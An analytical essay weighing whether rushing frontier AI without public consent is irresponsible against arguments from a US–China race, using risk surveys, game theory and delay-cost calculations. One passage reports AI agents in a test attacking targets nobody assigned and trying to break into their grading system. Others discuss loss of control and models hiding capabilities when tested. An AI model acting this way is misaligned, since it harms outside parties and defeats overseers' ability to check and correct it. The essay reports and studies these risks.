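# Is It Irresponsible to Rush AI Without Public Consent, or Does an Arms Race Leave No Choice?

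## The two arguments and the terms needed to judge them

The dispute over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies may quickly build ever more capable AI systems under few binding rules and without asking the public. Critics make the *responsibility argument* that this is irresponsible because everyone would share the harm if the systems went badly wrong. Defenders of speed answer with the *race argument* that rivals, above all the United States and China, will build the systems anyway, and that a company or country that holds back only gives away the lead.

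The two arguments came into direct conflict in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Three days later Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) that Chinese state media saw the proposal as an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

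### The technology in dispute

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Restraint* is any deliberate slowing, limit or pause in developing them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts counted three things as slowing down: cutting the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident the work is safe. Amodei's *pacing* is a mild form of restraint in which companies would continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

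*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The US government uses a similar term much more broadly. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI. That is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The one-word, lower-case *superintelligence* keeps its older, narrower meaning.

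*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) separates the alignment problem, whether a very capable system's goals would stay consistent with human values, from the control problem, whether people could contain such a system or switch it off. People could still correct some misalignment in a system they can control. If both alignment and control fail, the result could be what people who model AI races call a *catastrophe*, an outcome ruinous for every competitor, whoever caused it.

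In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems design and train their own successors with little human work. Amodei writes that this is starting to happen across the industry. It raises the stakes for both sides of the dispute. Connor Martin, a national-security specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that once models are more capable than the people who design and train them, people can no longer impose their will on them. Defenders of speed worry that the same process could turn a rival's lead of a few months into a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

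### The responsibility argument

Set out in steps, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. Developing frontier AI in haste carries grave risks, and these fall on everyone, including people who neither build nor use it.
2. The people exposed have not consented to the risks, in person or through their representatives.
3. More time would reduce the risks, or would allow the public to decide whether to accept them.
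4. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent when waiting would reduce the risk or allow them to decide.

Therefore developing frontier AI in haste is wrong.

Critics often leave premise 4 unspoken, but without it nothing moral follows from the first three. Some of the people who make the argument work or have worked at the companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Evidently, someone can accept a very strong form of premise 1 and still hesitate to call the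 company irresponsible.

Premise 3 contains an "or", so a critic needs to show only one half of it. Even if another two years of research did nothing for alignment, the public could still use that time to decide. Many critics want both progress on alignment and a public decision. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

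A decision by the public would involve *public deliberation*, which is informed discussion, among citizens or their representatives, that can affect the decision. An opinion poll doesn't require any discussion. Before Trump renamed AI, for example, he asked his followers on social media to choose between two names, and they could vote without hearing a reason for either. Stanciuc notes that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order cited no other consultation.

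### The race argument

The premises on the other side continue the numbering.

5. A rival will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
6. The rival's lead would be worse than the added risk that comes from our own haste.
7. The rivals cannot agree on restraint, or could not check that each was keeping to it.

Therefore we have no real choice but to keep going at full speed.

"We" may be a company or a country. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the national version, which holds that a state, usually the United States, should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because racing serves its own interest. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks. They say the view rests on four assumptions, one of which is premise 5. They point out that the urgency disappears if China has no plans to build such a system rapidly.

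Support for premise 6 extends well beyond the opponents of regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety rules, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. But Anthropic, whose head, Amodei, wants to slow down, writes in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Amodei and Johnson therefore agree with much of premise 6 but disagree about whether it leaves room to slow down.

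Premise 7 matters because few critics want one country to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and cites the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an enforced treaty that includes China. Saying that a lone country would fall behind doesn't answer that proposal. An opponent has to show that the treaty is out of reach or that *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping to an agreed limit, would fail. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, but that doesn't make it impossible.

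Premises 5 to 7 can all be true even if AI is dangerous. This is the most important logical feature of the race argument, and critics who respond with more evidence of danger tend to miss it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100 for us, a rival's lead without a catastrophe is a loss of 50, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race.

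| We | The rival | Chance of catastrophe | Our expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | races | 20% | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 |
| race | races | 30% | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × ½ × 50 = 47.5 |
| hold back | holds back | 5% | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

If a rival races, joining the race raises the danger from 20 to 30 percent, but it is still our better reply. Premise 5 confines us to the first two rows, and premise 7 rules out the third, which is far better than either. Premise 6 supplies the figure of 50, and the recommendation to race depends on it. If our loss from the rival's lead were only 10, holding back would lose 28 and racing 33.5, so holding back would be better. Racing becomes the better choice when that loss exceeds about 22. Modellers call this quantity, how much worse a player finds a rival's safe success than its own, *enmity*.

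The table also shows that a rival's lead does us additional harm only in worlds without a catastrophe, where the rival has kept control of what it built. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) identifies an unstated assumption behind national races, that the state that develops AGI will be able to control it. If nobody could control it, no one would gain a lead worth having. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will also divert time and money from safety research, which bears on premise 1, and encourage secrecy, which makes a robust public debate harder and so bears on premise 2.

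### Three senses of "no choice"

The conclusion of the race argument can mean that slowing down is impossible, that it has drawbacks that are too great, or that failing to slow down is excusable. Speakers switch between these meanings, and each needs different evidence.

If "no choice" means that slowing down is *impossible*, the claim is hard to defend for companies. Even two prominent opponents of a government-imposed slowdown hold that each company is free to slow itself. Johnson said that companies wanting to slow down should do so. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", in a post that Garekar (2026) quotes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Grace adds that whole countries forgo valuable technologies for ethical or safety reasons. She notes that hardly any pursue human cloning, and that as far as she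 knows they never explicitly agreed not to.

On the *too costly* reading, slowing down is possible but leaves whoever slows worse off than racing would. This is the version in the table above and the one game theory can examine. It raises the question of who bears the loss. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors would likely punish a slowdown. A loss to shareholders might explain why a company keeps racing, but it would not show that the public is better off when the company does.

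The third meaning is closer to a plea of duress. A bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint could have refused, but we don't blame him for complying. Still, someone who offers an excuse concedes that something was wrong with the act. On this reading both arguments could be sound, because rushing could be wrong even if those who rush are not to blame. Excuses are also weaker when the people offering them helped create the pressure. Transformer describes how Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration to tell the president that America must win the AI war. An executive who has promoted the race has a weak claim to be excused by it, though his having promoted it doesn't make premise 5 false.

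### Which race?

Companies race one another for customers, investors and staff, while states race for power and security. This difference matters for premise 7 because a government can bind all the companies in its country, but states have no such government above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that regulation can sometimes control races to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety to keep up, but that this is difficult beyond the borders of a sovereign state. The two races are still connected. When Johnson cites China as the reason for refusing a moratorium, he uses the race between states to reject a rule that could stop the race between American companies.

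An arms race in the strict sense is a third kind of contest, in which states accumulate weapons against each other. Military AI partly fits this description. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports that armed forces already use AI for surveillance, targeting and autonomous operations. A state could limit autonomous weapons without limiting general-purpose models, or do the reverse. The contests overlap because military planners may see AGI as a revolution in warfare, but armies' purchases of AI-guided drones are weak evidence that anyone is rushing to build superintelligence.

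### The terms of game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The *players* are those who choose, a *strategy* is a plan of action available to a player, and a *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers.

Two bakeries on the same street, A and B, are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, they keep their customers and get a day off. If only one opens, it draws customers from the other. If both open, they sell about as much bread as before but work a longer week. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

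| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by opening whether B closes (4 against 3) or opens (2 against 1). Opening is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, one that is better than the alternatives whatever the other player does, and the same is true for B. So both open and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both closed. A game with this structure is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both opening is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

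Now suppose customers resent a bakery that breaks a shared day of rest, so that opening alone earns 2 instead of 4. A should still open if B opens, but should now close if B closes, since 3 beats 2. Neither bakery has a dominant strategy any more, and there are two Nash equilibria, one with both open and one with both closed. Distrust keeps the bakeries open in this second game, and a believable promise could be enough to close them. In the first game a promise does nothing, because a baker who is sure the other will close has even more to gain by opening. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, would help there.

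Martin says the AI companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Taken literally, that describes the second game better than the first, because a player in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even with that assurance. Much of the case for "no choice" depends on which game the rivals are in.

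The premises are open to separate tests, some moral, some factual and some mathematical.

| Premise | Where the test comes |
|---|---|
| 1. Grave risks that fall on everyone | Whether haste without consent is irresponsible |
| 2. No consent | Whether haste without consent is irresponsible |
| 3. Time would reduce the risk or allow consent | How the public could decide, and how long it would take; Models of races over time |
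| 4. Imposing such risks is wrong | Whether haste without consent is irresponsible |
| 5. A rival will build it anyway | Whether there is a race, and what winning it would bring |
| 6. The rival's lead would be worse than the risk of haste | Whether there is a race, and what winning it would bring; then the three sections on games and models |
| 7. Restraint is impossible to agree or check | Whether one company or one country can slow down first; Whether rival states could agree and check each other |

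## Whether haste without consent is irresponsible

*Irresponsible* can mean reckless or negligent, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes the two. A reckless person knows about a risk and takes too few precautions, like someone who drives a car knowing that its brakes are bad. A negligent person misses a risk that reasonable care would have revealed. The heads of the leading AI companies have warned of the dangers for years, so the charge against them has to be recklessness. But knowingly putting other people at some risk isn't always reckless, since every driver does it. Critics also have to show that the risk from rushing AI is too large, or that the people who bear it have a valid complaint despite the benefits.

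### How large the risk is

The most familiar figures come from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked separate groups one of three versions of a question about extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, to see how much the wording mattered.

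| Chance that this happens because of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These estimates are unreliable. The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could end humanity, yet its median is twice as high. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 15 percent of the people they contacted took part. In an experiment they cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The survey's respondents also misjudged the pace of progress. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium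 Prize problem, within 27 years, and by September 2026, as Noah Smith notes, AI had solved one. They could be wrong about the danger too, in either direction.

Most of the researchers surveyed did not favor slowing AI progress. Asked what pace would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35 percent chose slower than at present, 38 percent faster, and 27 percent the current speed. But 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

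Later studies have done little to make the estimates more certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a newer survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Knowing more may cause worry, or worried people may read more about safety. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the chance at 50.5 percent on average, but these were people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

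Some people doubt that this risk exists. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen argued that AI will never want to kill anyone, because it is code that people write and control, and evolution never gave it a drive to survive. He also asked what observation could prove the worriers wrong. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives the usual answer to the first argument. Whatever an AI's goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and controls more resources, so a very capable system with the wrong goal could come into conflict with people even without a survival instinct.

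An incident in July 2026 bears on Andreessen's assumption of control. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack the targets they chose, the attacks had nothing to do with their task, and they also tried to break into the system that was grading them. They hurt no one and did little economic damage. The incident shows that agents can attack targets their developers never gave them, but it doesn't show that they would kill people. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI, although he adds that milder incidents have happened at his own company, Anthropic.

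In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. That may be true, but it doesn't support rushing, because nobody agreed to those harms either.

Some of the warnings come from insiders. Coxon, who resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he is right. Others had left with similar warnings, and Smith lists Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024). Hubinger, who gave the estimate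 of more than 10 percent, added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. People who fear AI may be likelier to take jobs in AI safety, which would push such estimates up, but these insiders also know the systems better than almost anyone.

Researchers in 2023 generally put the risk from AI at about a few percent, and insiders' recent estimates are higher. These estimates don't measure the risk, but a driver who believed there was a 5 percent chance of killing the passengers would be irresponsible to set off, even if nobody had measured that chance.

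### Risk without consent

Häggström begins by imagining you in the back of a taxi with two members of your family. The bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would of course refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The possible benefits and the possible loss were both much greater than in the taxi, and nobody had a reliable figure for the risk. The driver asked the passengers first, but Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he might have been risking.

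GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes someone who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most of us still think the decision was wrong.

It is harder to say what rule the driver and the sender of the load have broken. The rule can't be "Never put anyone at risk without consent", since that would forbid driving through a town. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether, if a harm violates someone's rights, imposing even a slight probability of that harm violates them too. If it always does, social life becomes impossible, but Nozick thought that exempting risks below some fixed probability looks arbitrary in a tradition that counts the theft of a single pin as a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests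 that each of us has a right not to be put at risk which other considerations can override, though it is difficult to say when they do.

One proposal, based on reciprocity, is that a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. I may drive near you because you may drive near me, and we are both better off in a society with cars. Frontier AI fits this model badly because hardly anyone outside the industry exposes its executives to a comparable danger. The benefits could still make up for that if they were large enough and reached the people at risk, but a company using this defence would have to show how a farmer who never uses its products is better off overall.

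Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, approaches the question by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it is, meaning how much would have to go unexpectedly wrong for it to happen. When a careful driver hits someone, something out of the ordinary has usually happened, such as a tyre bursting. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning a superintelligent system, that system could fail without any such freak accident, which counts against the AI companies.

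Even if people have a strong right against imposed risk, it remains unclear whose agreement would be enough. In medicine, each patient can refuse. But Häggström observes that if every person on Earth could refuse a technology, any project that affects many people would in effect be banned, and progress would stop. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. His later essay *Full speed ahead!* sets the threshold at a solid majority of the world's population. Premises 2 and 4 of the responsibility argument are much more plausible if "consent" means collective consent rather than a veto for each individual.

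Delaying AI can also affect people without their consent. Someone with a fatal disease, for example, hasn't agreed to wait longer for a cure. The usual reply is that endangering people is worse than failing to help them, and a company that declines to build something only fails to help. But a government that forbids the work also stops others from helping, so a ban needs public backing too. The argument from consent therefore supports a public decision more directly than it supports restraint.

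### Irreversible harm and precaution

Critics often add that extinction, unlike most harms, leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, and they appeal to the precautionary principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle in international treaties and European law covers cases where scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but can't yet prove it. Governments may then act, and often should. This answers the objection that nobody has proved AI is dangerous. But the principle doesn't determine how much governments should do, and a requirement to test models would satisfy it as well as a pause would.

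*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of a stricter principle for catastrophes, which he called the "Rawlsian Core" after John Rawls. Under this principle, we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It applies only when the threat is realistic, we lack reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes of the other options are unacceptable, and we care relatively little about what we could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees.

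AI arguably meets the first three conditions, but people disagree about the fourth, that we care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees. Someone content with ordinary life and progress can easily accept it. For someone who is dying, that minimum is death, and the possible gain is their life. The principle can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that the fourth condition holds.

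Precaution also needs a limit. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) points out that existential risks seem to give us unlimited reasons for precaution, even if it means dropping every other project. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes developing AI slowly until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. This limit is very demanding, but it is at least definite.

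Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that each new model may add very little to the danger while the whole series adds a great deal, so releases that each look worth the risk may not be worth it together. Häggström gives an example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If a company applied that figure to each release separately, the chance of extinction after 35 releases would be just over half. Companies now decide on each model without anyone deciding on the series as a whole, which seems to me the most serious practical fault in the present arrangement.

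### Private firms deciding for everyone

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter said that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

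The companies kept training more powerful models instead of pausing, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023. Yet within three months of the letter, the heads of several leading companies had publicly accepted its fears. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes the one-sentence statement they signed in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

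The people who decide to rush AI have different interests from the people at risk, which is a stronger complaint than that they are unelected. Nobody elects the heads of drug companies either, but a regulator can keep their drugs off the market. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

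Putting a government in charge would not guarantee either consent or safety. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead although, as Häggström says, those in charge did not know for certain that it was safe. They worked in secret for an elected government, and the public had no say. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that even democracy always minimizes existential risk. A critic can accept this and still hold that the choice belongs to the public, but that objection is about legitimacy and would apply even if the companies were choosing well.

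### What delay would cost

Defenders of speed also make a moral argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will kill people, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He is right that caution can kill. Grace gives the example of strep A vaccines, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

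A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to the case for speed, that safe superintelligence would end all death from the day it arrived. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction, it saves that fraction of 8.2 billion lives on average. The gain and the loss are equal at

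60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percent.

If only people now alive count, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A cut from 5 percent to 4 would save 82 million lives on average, while the delay would lose 60 million. Other assumptions change the break-even point substantially.

| Assumption | Cut needed, in percentage points |
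|---|---|
| As above | 0.73 |
| The delay lasts two years | 1.5 |
| AI would prevent only one death in ten | 0.07 |
| AI cures diseases without lengthening the normal lifespan, and we count years of life (10 for each death from delay, 40 for each person alive) | 0.18 |
| We also count 10 quadrillion possible future people | 0.0000006 |

The case for delay also depends on the starting risk, and much of the disagreement between Andreessen and his critics is over how large that risk is. If it is 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey, a one-year delay has to remove about a seventh of it to be worthwhile. If it is 1 percent, the delay has to remove nearly three-quarters. Anyone who puts the risk below 0.7 percent can reject the delay outright on the first row's assumptions, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't justify it.

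Häggström reports the figure for future people as a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If future people count, almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting a year. But Bostrom (2026) also makes a careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people now alive, 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but will die of the disease without it.

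His simplest model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent. The model only compares launching now with never launching, so these limits don't show that launching at such odds would be wise when waiting could reduce the risk.

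Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. His formula implies that we should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. That rate is too high for a short delay because it implies 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The table gives results for both his rate and the actual one.

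| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch at a risk of (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch at a risk of (real death rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

If the risk is 10 percent and safety work can halve it every year, Bostrom's own figures imply an optimal wait of about a year and a half, or nearly three and a half years with the real death rate. If safety work is slow, the best choice under his figures is to launch at once. So even the best argument for speed depends on how much researchers could reduce the risk during a delay.

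In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving them priority favours speed. This is awkward for critics who speak for everyone. Häggström replies that the paper never mentions consent, leaves out future generations, and ignores what people actually want. He suspects that few would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The objection about consent seems right, because a calculation of other people's life expectancy can't stand in for their agreement. In the online discussion, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's own concedes that he would not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered.

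### What the extra time would buy

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause "made little sense" because he couldn't see what researchers would do with it. Models then could not act coherently on their own, and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, Amodei writes, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

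His change of mind is reasonable as far as alignment research goes. But the 2023 letter also called for time to write shared safety rules and build up public oversight, and neither required more capable models to study. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

Bostrom also thinks that time is more useful when the dangerous system is close. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, when researchers can examine it directly. He thinks it will then stay fast for about a year before slowing down. He advises moving quickly until the system exists and pausing briefly before putting it to wide use. But a late pause leaves little room for error. If AI systems are already helping to build their successors, the moment to pause may be short and hard to recognise.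 A late pause also relies on tests, and Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model able to recognise a test may hide what it can do.

Research may not be able to fix some dangers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) suggests that the risk could lie in general intelligence itself rather than in design flaws. If so, extra time would be useful mainly for deciding whether to build generally intelligent systems.

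Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly handled pause could raise the risk. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. These are possibilities, not findings, but any risk they add would have to be subtracted from the safety gained by pausing before comparing that gain with the break-even figure.

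If we start from Hubinger's 10 percent risk and assume that two years of work would remove a third of it, the delay would cut the risk by 3.3 percentage points. A two-year delay needs a cut of only 1.5 points to save as many people alive today as it would lose. Someone who accepts those figures can't defend full speed by pointing to the people AI would save. They would have to argue instead that the two years aren't really available, because a rival would use them to get ahead.

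## How the public could decide, and how long it would take

Two years of delay might also give the public time to decide, depending on what counts as a decision. The best-known demand for a public decision is the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published on 22 October (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national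 security adviser.

### What would count as public buy-in

The signers disagree about what the proposal calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's reading leaves out the second condition, the public's agreement, which a company would still need after proving its system safe.

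The statement doesn't specify whose public has to agree, by what majority, or who would certify the result. A majority in an opinion poll can be gone a month later. A vote in Congress would represent only Americans. Häggström's threshold, a solid majority of the world's population, is clear enough, but no existing institution could hold the vote.

The word "strong" suggests more than a bare majority, and with good reason. Many constitutions require a supermajority for changes that are hard to undo, and superintelligence might be harder to undo than any of them. The most workable reading is a vote by an elected legislature or the public, with a clear margin, after informed discussion. The prohibition would stay in place until that vote if the public were undecided. This default fits the view that those who impose a risk should have to win consent first, though it will frustrate people who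 hope superintelligence will bring them a cure.

### What the polls measure

The institute released a poll of Americans along with its statement. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", as Greg Colbourn worded it in a comment on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Another 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the 95 percent would include anyone who had no opinion or wanted fast development under a few rules.

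In 2026, pollsters with no stake in the statement asked more simply whether AI is moving too fast. They include Fox News, YouGov (2026), the Pew Research Center in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, whose results appear in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

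| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (the *use* of AI) | registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | adults; 16% not sure | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | adults | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC in Labow, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, margin ±2.9 points | 64% | 27% | 8% |

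Four pollsters with different wordings all found a clear majority, so the result is solid. Opinion may be growing more partisan, however. At the start of June, YouGov found 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying "too quickly". The figures were 76 and 54 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. Republican leaders had by then begun attacking a slowdown as a gift to China, which may explain the wider gap, but the two pollsters also used different samples and questions.

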